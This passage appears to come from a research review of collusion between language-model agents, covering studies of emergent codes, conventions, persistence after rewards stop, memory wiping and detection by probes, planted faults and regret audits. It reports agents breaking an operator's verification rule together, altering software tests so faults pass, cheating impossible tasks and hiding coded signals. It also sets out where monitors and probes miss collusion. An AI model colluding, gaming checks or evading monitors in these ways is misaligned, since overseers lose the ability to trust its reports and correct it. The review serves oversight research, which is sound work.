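The agents in this game had every reason to agree, and the prompt told the sender to develop consistent codes. The experiment therefore shows that these agents can develop and keep a code, but not that two checkers would invent one to hide a waived fault. Notebooks may also reveal the code to an overseer who reads them. One sender's notebook stated that A meant red, B small and C blue, while the messages themselves showed only strings of letters.

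Agents that remember more may be able to coordinate with shorter messages. In *Memory Is Communication*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this trade-off by finding which combinations of stored and transmitted bits let an agent reach a given level of performance. In a first test, pairs of agents played 40 rounds of a similar game with messages of one, two or three letters. When the target was never deliberately repeated, they needed 2.67 letters on average to reach 85% accuracy. When it was repeated with a probability of 0.95, one letter was enough.

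That is easy to explain, since a receiver that ignored the message and guessed the previous target would already be right about 95% of the time. When the targets followed a fixed cycle that the agents had to discover, predictability did not shorten the messages, so memory replaced communication only where the pattern was obvious. Because the agents kept their history throughout, the test cannot show how much of the reduction in message length came from memory. Still, the result gives overseers a reason not to treat a narrow message channel as proof that agents share little information.

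### Conventions across a population

Agents that rarely meet the same partner can also agree on a label. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed this with groups of 24 agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions, and its prompt did not mention the group.

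Ashery and colleagues tested four models, and groups of agents running each model came to use a single letter. Groups of up to 200 agents did so too, at a similar speed relative to their size. The agents agreed on a letter despite random pairing and a short memory, which can weaken a convention based on punishment.

One letter won more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had no initial preference. With only two letters to choose from, agents almost always kept a letter that had just succeeded and dropped one that had just failed. By the third interaction, however, they reacted differently to equivalent histories depending on which letter had succeeded, and repeated play amplified the difference. A deployer who tests agents one at a time, with empty memories, would miss this kind of tendency.

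A small group of agents that always used another letter could convert the whole population if the group was large enough. The required size depended on the model and on which letter the population already used. These thresholds do not apply to a few honest checkers trying to convert a colluding pool, because agents in the naming game switch when they benefit from matching the minority, and checkers have different reasons to report.

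The naming game is most relevant to how agents choose among the many conventions that the folk theorem allows. Two checkers that would both gain from taking turns still have to agree on who waives first, which amounts to agreeing on a label. Ashery and colleagues show that language models can reach this kind of agreement from a few remembered interactions, without discussing it. Their results do not show whether the agents would keep to a convention if one of them could gain by breaking it.

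In most organisations, agents work often with some colleagues and never with others. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, put 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash into fixed networks in which each could meet only three neighbours. They compared four decentralised networks, where a few steps connect any two agents, with four that they call centralised, where agents form tighter clusters and fewer links connect the clusters. The agents played the naming game with a memory of 2, 5 or 10 interactions, over 432 runs of 1,600 rounds each. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest memory.

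| Network | Recall | Matches in the last 50 rounds | Rounds until the number of conventions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Longer memory left more competing conventions in both kinds of network. In the centralised networks, it also made the agents settle much sooner, because each cluster quickly fixed on its own letter and kept it. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the agents' choices closely followed a simple rule, which is to expect partners to repeat their recent choices and to match those choices. Under that rule, an agent with a longer memory gives more weight to old choices, so it is slower to follow a change among its neighbours.

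Agents that linked different clusters matched their partners less often than other agents did, and the gap was wider with five or ten remembered interactions than with two. These linking agents kept meeting neighbours with conflicting habits, and a longer memory preserved more of the conflict. If checkers' conventions also split into clusters, two checkers that colluded smoothly within their own teams could fail to coordinate when an operator first paired them, and their reports on each other would make both look honest.

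## What keeps collusion going after its reward stops or a partner is replaced

An operator who discovers that two checkers have been breaking a rule together can change the reward, replace one of the checkers or clear their memory. Which of these works depends on what is sustaining the collusion, which may differ from what started it. Cahyono tested each option separately on pairs of language-model agents that were already colluding.

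### A rule the agents could not follow and still accept

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a Python function against its specification and record whether it has a bug. Each then sends its partner two messages of up to 200 characters and accepts or rejects the partner's work. The operator's rule allows an agent to accept only if it has the partner's complete log of tool calls. The log runs from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, which is too long for the messages, so an agent can comply only by rejecting.

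The reward favours the opposite. An agent earns 10 points if its own verdict is correct and another 10 if its partner reaches the correct verdict on its work. Usually both have done sound work, so each earns 20 points if both accept and nothing if both reject. The agents are told to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, but they usually can't do both.

After each round, the agents learn what they earned and write a private reflection on why. A round counts as collusive if both accept.

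### Many continuations of the same history

Cahyono kept the reward in place until each pair had played two rounds in which both agents accepted, then saved the transcript. On average this took six rounds for GPT-6-Luna, three for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and nearly seven for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. He then resumed each transcript repeatedly, usually for five more rounds, changing one factor each time.

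All continuations of a history share the same past and the same upcoming tasks, so apart from randomness in the models' outputs, any difference between them must come from the change. The experiment covers 45 histories (15 per model) and 1,325 runs. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
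| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops without notice, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward never paid (separate pairs) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents needed a reward to start colluding but not to continue. Pairs that never received one did not collude once in ten rounds. DeepSeek and Gemini pairs kept colluding at almost the same rate even when every round included a notice that rewards were no longer paid. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell to 56%, but it fell in only 8 of the 15 histories, so the drop could be due to chance. GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded about as often (59%) when Cahyono also removed the instruction to maximise their reward, which had stayed in the prompt, so that instruction does not seem to explain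 why they continued.

The notice also said that the verification protocol was unchanged, but not that the agents' earlier acceptances had broken the rule. Some agents may have taken their usual practice to be the protocol. One DeepSeek agent noted that the reward had ended, then reasoned "still follow protocol. Accept." A Gemini agent saw the conflict more clearly. It recalled that strict compliance had failed and a pragmatic approach had been rewarded, described itself as torn now that there was no reward, and accepted.

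The penalty did not give agents a points incentive to reject sound work. An agent that accepted sound work gained 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 10 for breaking the rule, so it ended with the same score as if it had rejected the work. Rejecting scored higher only when the work was faulty. Cahyono did not test a larger penalty.

The audit message included the same 10-point penalty, along with an explanation that the agent had broken the policy by accepting work without the complete log. GPT-6-Luna's collusion then fell in all 15 histories. The explanation therefore reduced this model's collusion much more than the lost points did, but it had little effect on the other two models.

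These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is in general. Cahyono kept only histories in which collusion formed within ten rewarded rounds, and pairs that take longer to start might also stop more easily. Small effects would be hard to see in DeepSeek and Gemini because their rates are so close to 100%.

To test whether agents were simply repeating their earlier behavior, Cahyono truncated the histories just before the first mutual acceptance, leaving mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on summaries. In the next round, 88 of 90 verdicts were acceptances, so the agents did not automatically repeat their rejections. But because the new rule made acceptance both permitted and profitable, the test shows less about whether an agent will repeat an acceptance that no longer earns anything.

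Models also differ in how often they continue a pattern of harmful actions. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models 100 scenarios in which the three previous actions had been harmful and asked them to choose the next one. With a neutral prompt, the strongest Claude and GPT-5 models never chose a harmful action, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 37% of scenarios and Gemini 3 Flash in 41%. Cahyono tested different models, and these scenarios involve no partner, but the DeepSeek and Gemini models were more persistent in both studies.

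### One colluder and one newcomer

To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory and left its partner's intact. The replacement kept the old agent's name, and neither agent knew about the change.

When a partner was replaced and the reward stopped at the same time, the new agent never accepted unverified work. This ended collusion by Cahyono's definition, which requires both agents to accept it. But the remaining colluder kept breaking the rule, accepting unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini.

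The new partner's rejections had some influence. GPT-6-Luna colluders had accepted 88% of the time with their old partners, and Gemini colluders 100%, so both partly returned to following the rule. Telling GPT-6-Luna's colluder about the replacement made no difference. It still accepted 73% of the time, and none of its 146 written reasons mentioned the new partner.

While the reward continued, newcomers soon learned to accept. They always began by rejecting, so no pair colluded in the first round after the replacement, but many had resumed by the fifth. The next table shows how often a pair reached two mutual acceptances within five rounds. The second figure in each cell is for pairs of the same models with both memories wiped.

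| Remaining colluder | GPT-6-Luna newcomer | DeepSeek newcomer | Gemini newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 50% / 13% | 80% / 33% | 40% / 7% |
| DeepSeek | 93% / 60% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 80% |
| Gemini | 47% / 13% | 100% / 60% | 87% / 27% |

Collusion re-formed with a newcomer from another developer in 69 of the 90 mixed-model runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents started afresh. All six mixed pairings differed in the same direction, but with 15 histories each, the speed-up is statistically clear in only two. The newcomer's readiness to accept matters a great deal. Collusion returned fastest with a DeepSeek newcomer, because DeepSeek agents learn to accept within a few rounds whoever they work with.

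A remaining colluder speeds up collusion with a new partner partly because only the newcomer still has to learn it. Fresh GPT-6-Luna agents accepted in 31% of their verdicts and remaining colluders in 75%. If those rates were independent, both agents would accept in about 23% of rounds, nearly twice the 12% that Cahyono measured for two fresh agents. With a colluder present, both actually accepted in 33% of rounds. Only the Gemini newcomers clearly accepted more often because of their partner, at 49% with a Gemini colluder and 22% in fresh pairs.

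Eschenbaum and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers, by contrast, lose their high prices when they meet an unfamiliar rival. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed different kinds of seller from the start. Two language models that aimed for long-run profit priced about 22% above the competitive level, and a large model paired with a smaller one priced 21% above it. When a language model was paired with a Q-learner, prices were only 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above it if the Q-learner was still learning. Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learners could not interpret the other seller's attempts to signal cooperation through its prices.

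A seller that keeps its price high beside an uncooperative rival loses customers. Cahyono's colluders did not face this loss, because an agent that accepts a summary loses nothing if its partner rejects it. The agent can also keep accepting summaries however its partner responds.

### Deleting some of the memory, or all of it

Wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in every history. Cahyono also deleted one part of both agents' memory at a time, as the reward stopped without notice. The table shows how often the agents then colluded.

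| Deleted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons written with each verdict | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Collusion continued in eight of the nine cases of partial deletion, though in only about a quarter of rounds for GPT-6-Luna without its written reasons. An operator would not have known in advance which part to delete. Deleting the chat affected GPT-6-Luna most and DeepSeek hardly at all. Deleting the private reflections, where an agent might be expected to record its intention to relax the rule, had little effect on any of the models.

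One part of the record can also make up for the loss of another. GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell to 26% without the written reasons, and to 3% when Cahyono deleted the reflections too. Gemini pairs that had openly agreed in the chat to accept summaries colluded in 96% of rounds after losing that chat, while pairs in which one agent had privately relaxed the rule fell to 22%. The pairs that had agreed openly had probably repeated the terms elsewhere, such as in their written reasons, so the agreement survived the deletion.

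Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a related problem for agents that turn experience into rules. Suppose an agent stores a faulty rule, follows it in several tasks and saves a record of each. If the operator deletes the rule, the agent can derive it again from those records, because they contain the actions that the rule produced. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, and they found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation. Their remedy is to discard each rule after use but keep the records. This prevents the agent from reusing the rule directly, but the agent can still derive it again from the records.

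Cahyono's other memory test kept the full history but limited how far back the agents could see. It used five GPT-6-Luna histories, and the visible window moved forward as the agents played.

| Memory after the reward stopped | Collusion, rounds 1–5 | Collusion, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 68% | 72% |
| Last five rounds | 24% | 0% |
| Last two rounds | 0% | not tested |
| None | 0% | not tested |

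(The two full-history figures come from separate sets of runs on the same histories.)

With a window of two rounds, collusion stopped immediately even though the agents could still see their latest mutual acceptance and the reward for it, so a recent example was not enough to sustain it. The longer history also contained earlier rounds in which they had followed the rule and earned nothing, and that contrast may have led them to accept. Cahyono did not test the two kinds of round separately.

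Under the five-round window, collusion faded as the rewarded rounds left the window. Cahyono concludes that GPT-6-Luna depends on its memory of the rewarded period and that unrewarded collusion does not sustain itself. The first conclusion fits the data well, but the test does not establish the second, because by the time the agents could see only unrewarded rounds, most of those rounds contained no collusion. A fairer test would fill the window with unrewarded acceptances.

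### Why repairing the rule worked at once

In a further test, Cahyono told the agents that the character limit no longer applied and that they could send complete logs. He then made Bob's work faulty for three rounds. Among agents with a history of collusion, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek each accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases, and Gemini accepted it in 2 of 45. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

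Once the repair gave Alice the complete log, she could follow the rule and still reach the correct verdict, so the rule no longer conflicted with the reward. In earlier rounds she had learned that a summary was good enough when the log could not fit. That lesson no longer applied, so she did not have to forget it or be caught using it.

The test measured whether Alice accepted bad work. Because the complete logs arrived, it doesn't show whether she would still have accepted a summary alone if Bob had sent one through the repaired channel. A smaller test with GPT-6-Luna gives a partial answer. Cahyono replaced the impossible rule with one that required the partner to quote the last line of its test output. Colluding agents almost always supplied the line, and they never accepted in the five cases where it was missing. This is a small sample, but it suggests that these agents would follow a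 rule they could satisfy.

An operator who cannot fix a task may still be able to give agents a legitimate alternative to completing it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted their instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. On the harder set of tasks, an option to stop and flag the problem for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. Cahyono's agents had no such option, because they could only accept or reject work, and they lost points for rejecting sound work.

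### Whether to call this collusion

The rewarded pairs broke the operator's rule and earned more by doing so, which fits the usual meaning of collusion. But the rule required them to reject everything, good or bad. If the operator wanted accurate verdicts, reading the summaries carefully served that purpose better than obeying the rule. Nakamura and colleagues measure collusion by how much it damages the system's intended objective, and many of the acceptances would not count by that standard. Cahyono himself calls the start of the behaviour a reasonable adaptation and treats its persistence as the problem.

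The name "collusion" also fits the persistence less well because a colluder that keeps accepting after the reward has ended, while its partner rejects, is not acting jointly or for a reward. It is not following an implicit convention either, since a convention depends on what each agent expects the other to do. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar test to social norms, requiring beliefs about what others do and what one ought to do, as well as matching behaviour. DeepSeek's colluders accepted 99% of the time whatever their partner did, so they seem to have acquired an individual habit. "Collusion" best describes the nine of 45 histories in which the agents explicitly agreed to accept each other's summaries.

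Cahyono also checked whether GPT-6-Luna's colluders would do worse things for each other, using ten histories in which the reward was still in place. In one test, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received the complete log. The partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no", but none of the 60 answers was a lie. In another test, Bob admitted that his work might be wrong and asked Alice to accept it as a favour, reminding her that he had accepted hers. She accepted wrong work in 2 of 27 cases. The agents were lenient about the form of the evidence, but they showed little loyalty to their partners in these tests.

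The two checkers who waive known faults are therefore doing something more serious than most of Cahyono's pairs did. His results show that a jointly learned breach of a rule can outlast its reward, but not that agents would knowingly pass bad work for as long.

### When a long record helps and when it hurts

Collusion ended in Cahyono's pilot when agents saw fewer past rounds, but Liu and colleagues found that a shorter memory often raised cooperation. The two results are compatible because the agents' records of past rounds contained different information in each study.

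In the games that Liu and colleagues used, an agent can gain by betraying its partner, and a long record still shows old betrayals. Cahyono's agents had nothing to gain from rejecting sound work, so they had little to retaliate against. Their records showed that they first obeyed without reward, then accepted and were rewarded. A longer record of this kind gives an agent more evidence for accepting again.

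Liu and colleagues' test with invented records of cooperation supports this explanation, because cooperation rose less when they left more of the real record in place. Neither study ran the opposite test, which would insert betrayals into a colluding pair's history, such as acceptances that turned out to be wrong and lost both agents points.

A long memory could either sustain or prevent collusion between the two checkers. A year of uninterrupted leniency would encourage more of it, but a few early reports might leave each checker wary of the other for months. An operator who shortens their memory without reading the record cannot tell whether the change removes the reasons for collusion or the wariness that prevents it.

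### Other tasks and other kinds of memory

Nearly all of Cahyono's evidence comes from one kind of task, and a small trial on another kind gave a more hopeful result. Five GPT-6-Luna pairs that had colluded while answering questions from a database kept colluding in 12 of 25 rounds after the reward stopped without notice. They colluded in only 1 of 25 rounds when a notice announced the stop, and in 1 of 20 after audit messages. When a newcomer that never accepted replaced one partner, the remaining colluder still accepted in half of its verdicts. Collusion may persist across more kinds of task when the reward stops silently than when the stop is announced, though five pairs are too few to be sure.

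Cahyono also tried two simulated markets, but neither could test whether collusion persists. In one, new sellers opened above the monopoly price, near the highest price allowed, so replacing a colluding seller ended the agreed price by pushing prices up. In the other, sellers with wiped memories read the public record of trades and matched the last price. A test of persistence needs newcomers that start out competitive or honest.

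The agents also kept complete transcripts, while many deployed agents work from notes. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found that notes can do more harm, though it studied single agents without a colluding partner. Its agents first completed ten harmless jobs in which a software test was out of date and they were right to change it. They then met new cases in which the test was right and the code was broken. When Claude Sonnet 5 had its own notes from the earlier jobs, it altered the test in 82% of the new cases so that the test no longer caught the fault. It did so in 1% of cases when it had the transcripts and 3% when it had no memory.

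The notes often left out the circumstances that had justified an action. In a separate experiment, users told agents to skip confirmation during minor clean-up work, and 93% of the agents' notes recorded a broader permission than the user had given. Liang and colleagues distinguish remembering (act, c₀), where c₀ is the original context, from remembering (act, ·), which applies in every context. An agent that follows the first memory exactly never acts outside c₀, so its error rate is zero, while an agent that follows the second acts wrongly whenever the new situation x differs from c₀, which raises its error rate to P(x ≠ c₀).

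Transcripts are not always safer than notes. For several models, the two led to about the same number of unsafe actions in tasks where agents worked through a batch of reviewed decisions. But the choice between them could matter for Cahyono's most successful remedy, which is to repair the channel so that the complete log fits. An agent that remembers "accept a summary when the complete log cannot fit" has no reason to accept one after the repair, but an agent whose note says only "accept summaries" may keep accepting them.

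## Detecting a convention that agents never state

Cahyono knew which of his pairs were colluding because he had counted how often they accepted unverified work. An operator usually starts with only a suspicion, and can examine what the agents write, what they do within an episode, how their actions vary across episodes and what their memories contain. Each kind of evidence can miss a convention or make honest agents look guilty.

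### Messages and written reasoning

Agents' messages can prove that they agreed to collude, but finding no such message is only weak evidence that they aren't colluding. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) studied committees of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 episodes, some members had private instructions to steer the vote towards an option that the evidence did not support. In 57% of these attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. A classifier that knew every member's public position caught only 5% of attempts when its threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of episodes without collusion. It caught 36% in a second task, where review boards decided whether to merge a flawed code change. These agents were told to collude, and agents that follow an unstated convention may have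 even less reason to mention it.

An overseer cannot clear an agent of collusion just because its written reasoning is truthful. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, had nine language models set prices over 300 rounds and compared their stated reasons with their pricing. In two-seller markets, GPT-5's account of what drove its prices fitted its behaviour best, yet its profit-based collusion index was 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5's index was 0.98, and when it stated a cooperative intention it priced accordingly. An overseer who read that reasoning could have spotted the coordination, so the claim in the paper's title that such monitoring "cannot" detect collusion is too strong.

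Agents might also hide a signal in the wording of harmless messages. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests for this by rewording a message without changing its meaning. If the partner's action changes much more than an outsider's, the sender and partner probably share a code. The difference was 0.59 when agents used only a code and close to zero without one. The test cannot detect a convention that depends on incentives alone, because there is no coded message to reword.

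### Memory and internal states

Stored notes show what an agent could have acted on. A's notebook may record that B waived A's last three faults, but the entry alone does not show that A was lenient because of it. The operator can test this by running the same review with and without the entry. Several parts of the memory may need this test, since Cahyono's pairs of agents often kept colluding after he deleted their private reflections.

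Learned values are harder to interpret. Arslan and colleagues compared the value tables of Q-learning sellers that could not see their rival's price. The correlation was 0.036 between the tables of fixed partners and 0.017 between those of sellers that had never met. Nearly half of the similarity between fixed partners therefore came from learning in the same kind of market.

If the agents are language models, an overseer can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Rose and colleagues found that probes trained on agents instructed to collude transferred only partly to collusion that arose without instructions. Mohsin and Rahman's results suggest one reason. They instructed some agents to collude, and gave others the same instruction plus a note that the agent had decided to refuse. Their best probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but when they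 removed the instruction and the private messages from the context, it ranked a colluder above a refuser only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe had mostly learned to recognise the text of the instruction, which is absent when agents follow an unstated convention.

### Why punishment is a misleading sign

Within an episode, an overseer can force one agent to break the suspected convention and see how its partner responds, as Calvano and colleagues did with pricing algorithms. If the partner responds to a price cut by lowering its own price, it may be punishing the other agent, but an honest competitor would also do this because it is the most profitable response.

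Arslan and colleagues subtract this ordinary response. They freeze a trained pair, let its prices settle, and follow two copies of the market for 25 rounds. One copy continues undisturbed. In the other, they force one seller to cut its price to four steps below its rival's. The calculation then has three parts:

1. Add up how much lower the rival's price is in the disturbed copy, over all 25 rounds. This is the raw response, E.
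2. Take the prices of the seller that made the cut in both copies, and calculate what a rival would have charged if it always gave the most profitable reply to the latest price. The difference between the copies is the ordinary response, E₀.
3. Subtract, so that the net response is E − E₀.

For fixed partners without messages, the raw response to a price cut was 6.99, where one price step for one round counts as 1. An ordinary competitor would have produced 3.38 of that, which leaves a net response of 3.61. In three of the four settings where sellers could see their rival's price, the ordinary response explained 32–50% of the apparent punishment, counting only cases where the rival could detect the cut. In the fourth, the net response was negative.

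The correction can also hide real punishment. The sellers' tables sorted prices into four broad groups, and in 43% of cases the forced cut did not move the price into a different group. The rival could not detect these cuts, so it never responded, yet the calculation still subtracted the response of a competitor that could detect them. A rival that punishes also keeps the other seller's price low for longer, which increases the ordinary response that is subtracted. After the correction, Arslan and colleagues could not tell whether fixed partners punished more than rotated ones. A positive net response is therefore better evidence of punishment than a raw price cut, but a net response near zero does not rule it out.

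Searching for punishment can also fail to detect a convention, because agents can keep prices high without punishing each other. In Arslan and colleagues' markets with hidden prices, fixed partners raised prices even though they could not retaliate, and the punishment score was zero in every test. One of the paper's criteria for collusion required a punishment pattern along with high and fairly equal profits. That criterion flagged 54 of 640 tests, none of them with hidden prices.

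### Checking for profitable deviations

An overseer can instead check whether an agent passed up an easy gain. When prices were hidden, a four-step price cut would have raised the agent's profit immediately and drawn no response in 80% of tests with fixed partners and 60% of tests with rotated partners. Profits were much lower with rotated partners, so this check also flags agents that have learned badly rather than colluded.

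Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, turn the idea into an audit of a single seller. It measures calibrated regret, the most that the seller could have gained per round by consistently replacing each price it charged with another:

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u(σ(pₜ)) − u(pₜ)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

Here pₜ is the price in round t, u is the profit from a price in that round, and σ is a replacement rule such as "charge 1.66 whenever you charged 1.93". The audit works as follows:

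1. In every round, the seller logs the probability it gave to each price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold.
2. The auditor estimates sales at the other prices by dividing each observed quantity by the probability of the price charged, and entering zero for prices not charged. If a seller charges a price one time in 20 and then sells 0.4 units, the entry is 8 in that round and 0 in the other 19, which averages to the correct 0.4.
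3. The auditor finds the best replacement for each price and calculates the regret.
4. If the auditor does not know the seller's cost, it repeats the calculation for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest regret.
5. It adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level.

In Calvano and colleagues' market, two sellers at the monopoly price of 1.93 each earn about 0.34 per period. A seller that switched to about 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.93 would earn 0.41, so its regret at the monopoly price is about 0.08. At the competitive price the regret is zero. The audit takes the rival's prices as given, so the regret is the same whether a threat kept the seller's price high or the seller never learned to undercut.

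Calibrated regret examines each price separately because a simpler measure of regret, which considers only overall earnings, can miss collusion. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, a seller charges 0.30 to buyers it knows to be unwilling to pay much and matches its partner's collusive price of 0.66 for everyone else. No single price would have earned the seller more overall, so the simpler measure shows no regret. Calibrated regret is positive because charging 0.60 whenever the seller charged 0.66 would have earned more.

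The audit depends heavily on what the auditor knows about costs. If the auditor allows for a cost of about 1.54 when the true cost is 1, a price of 1.93 is the best response to a rival charging 1.93, and both sellers pass. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found this problem with Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. The sellers' regret was high when the auditor used a narrow, accurate cost range, but low when the range extended far above the true cost.

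The guarantee also requires a great deal of data. Suppose a seller has 15 possible prices, the highest of which is 1, and charges each at least 1% of the time. The formula in the 2024 paper requires about 17 billion rounds to bring the margin of error down to 0.05 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and the actual error may be much smaller, but a seller that rarely experiments can fail even if it prices competitively. The 2025 version no longer requires a seller to try every price. It assumes the highest regret that the data allow for untried prices, and the seller passes if that regret is still low. In both versions, the result covers only one run of the algorithm and does not show how it would behave with another partner.

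The operator of the two checkers has an advantage over a market regulator, because it sets their rewards and so knows how much reward they lose each time they waive a fault. But it can calculate a checker's regret only if it knows that the work contained a fault.

### Measuring the loss to the team

Nakamura and colleagues measure regret from the deployer's side. In one of their tasks, six agents divide up software tickets, and a formula scores every possible allocation. The team's regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agents' score. Even honest teams fall short of the best allocation, so the researchers also compare the result with the same team's result under normal conditions.

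The coalition advantage measures whether the suspected colluders did better than the other agents. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the suspects' average regret, so a positive value means the suspects did better. If the other agents could each have earned 0.4 more points and the suspects 0.1 more, the advantage is 0.3.

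Nakamura and colleagues gave two of the six agents a secret channel, without telling them to pursue another goal, and had GPT-4o mini judge the messages for signs of collusion. In a test of six models, the messages and the actions often disagreed:

| Models | Messages looked collusive | Coalition gained an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o mini | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | No |
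| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini | No | Yes |

The Kimi agents planned collusion in their messages but did not carry it out effectively. With Kimi K2 Instruct, better choices were still available when the colluders' turn came, and letting them go first barely helped, so their poor results were not mainly due to other agents taking the best tickets. An overseer who read only the messages would have overestimated the harm from the Kimi agents and missed the gains of the Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini pairs.

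A coalition advantage does not prove an agreement, because two agents can benefit from a private channel just by avoiding duplicate work. The method also needs a score for the best possible outcome, which the operator of a real software team rarely has.

### Planted faults and patterns across episodes

Operators can create a known outcome by planting faults in the work that checkers review. Suppose an honest checker passes 5% of planted faults by mistake. If a pair also agrees to waive one review in ten, it passes about 15%. The number of planted faults needed to tell these rates apart is approximately

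n = [(1.645√(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₁−p₀)]²,

where p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.15. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of accusing an honest pair and an 80% chance of catching a colluding one. The result is about 43 faults for one pair. (This uses the normal approximation. To keep the false-alarm rate strictly below 5%, the operator needs 52 faults and should raise the alarm at six or more passes.)

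Ten agents form five pairs if the pairings are fixed and 45 if they rotate. An operator that plants 43 faults a week, enough to test one pair, needs five weeks to test all the fixed pairs and 45 weeks to test every pair under rotation. If it uses a 5% threshold for each of the 45 tests, it should expect about two false alarms even if every pair is honest. Limiting the chance of any false alarm to 5% requires a stricter threshold, which more than doubles the number of faults needed per pair.

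Combining the results for each checker across all its partners can reduce the work, but only if the checker is lenient with most of them:

| Pattern of leniency among ten agents | How the operator groups results | Faults per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular pairs | By pair | 43 | 1,935 |
| A checker is lenient with everyone | By checker | 43 | 430 |
| A checker is lenient with one partner | By checker | about 2,540 | about 25,400 |
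| Every checker is lenient with everyone | Whole pool | 43 | 43 |

In the third row, the checker passes 15% of one partner's faults and 5% of the other eight partners', so its average is only 6.1%. Grouping by checker is therefore better for finding a general habit, such as one learned in training, while grouping by pair is better for finding a favour to one partner. An operator that doesn't know which to expect can start with the test by checker, which takes less work, and then use new faults to test the pairs that already look suspicious.

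The faults should be ones that honest checkers nearly always catch. The best review agent in Yang and colleagues' test missed about 28% of real bugs, and distinguishing a miss rate of 38% from one of 28% would take about 132 faults. But easy faults will not reveal a convention that covers only difficult ones. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, so the operator should vary the code and the type of fault.

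The order of outcomes can reveal a convention sooner than their average can. Suppose the operator plants a fault in each checker's work every day, and each checker passes half of these faults. If the two checkers act independently, exactly one of them will report a fault on about half the days. The chance that exactly one reports on each of ten consecutive days is 1 in 1,024, so such a run is strong evidence that they are taking turns.

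Behaviour may also change at a known date. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in a bluffing game where two players could adopt a secret channel. Once they had the channel, their rate of challenging other players fell from 97.6% to 30.7%. Reid and colleagues cite a similar pattern in German petrol stations. In markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Such comparisons need data from before the convention began, and nothing else important can change at the same time. They do not work for checkers that were lenient from their first day.

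### Honest agents that look collusive

Detectors can mistake honest teamwork for collusion. Mohsin and Rahman gave some agents a private channel and an honest reason to coordinate. Their reconstruction of a published detector, which flags agents whose internal activity differs from normal, flagged 76% of these honest agents and 88% of the colluders. In Denamganaï's markets, a monitor that read every seller's messages flagged 9 of the 10 markets that had no collusion. Operators should therefore test a detector on honest teams that share information and plan together, as well as on agents working alone, before relying on it.

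If collusion is rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe on agents that had all received the same instruction and chosen freely whether to follow it. It caught 45% of attempts and raised false alarms in 1% of innocent episodes. If one group in a hundred colludes, about two thirds of the probe's alarms will be false.

Agents can also act alike because they respond to the same conditions. Hartline and colleagues give the example of business hotels that all charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher. Their audit allows for this, because each hotel can be making its best response to that demand.

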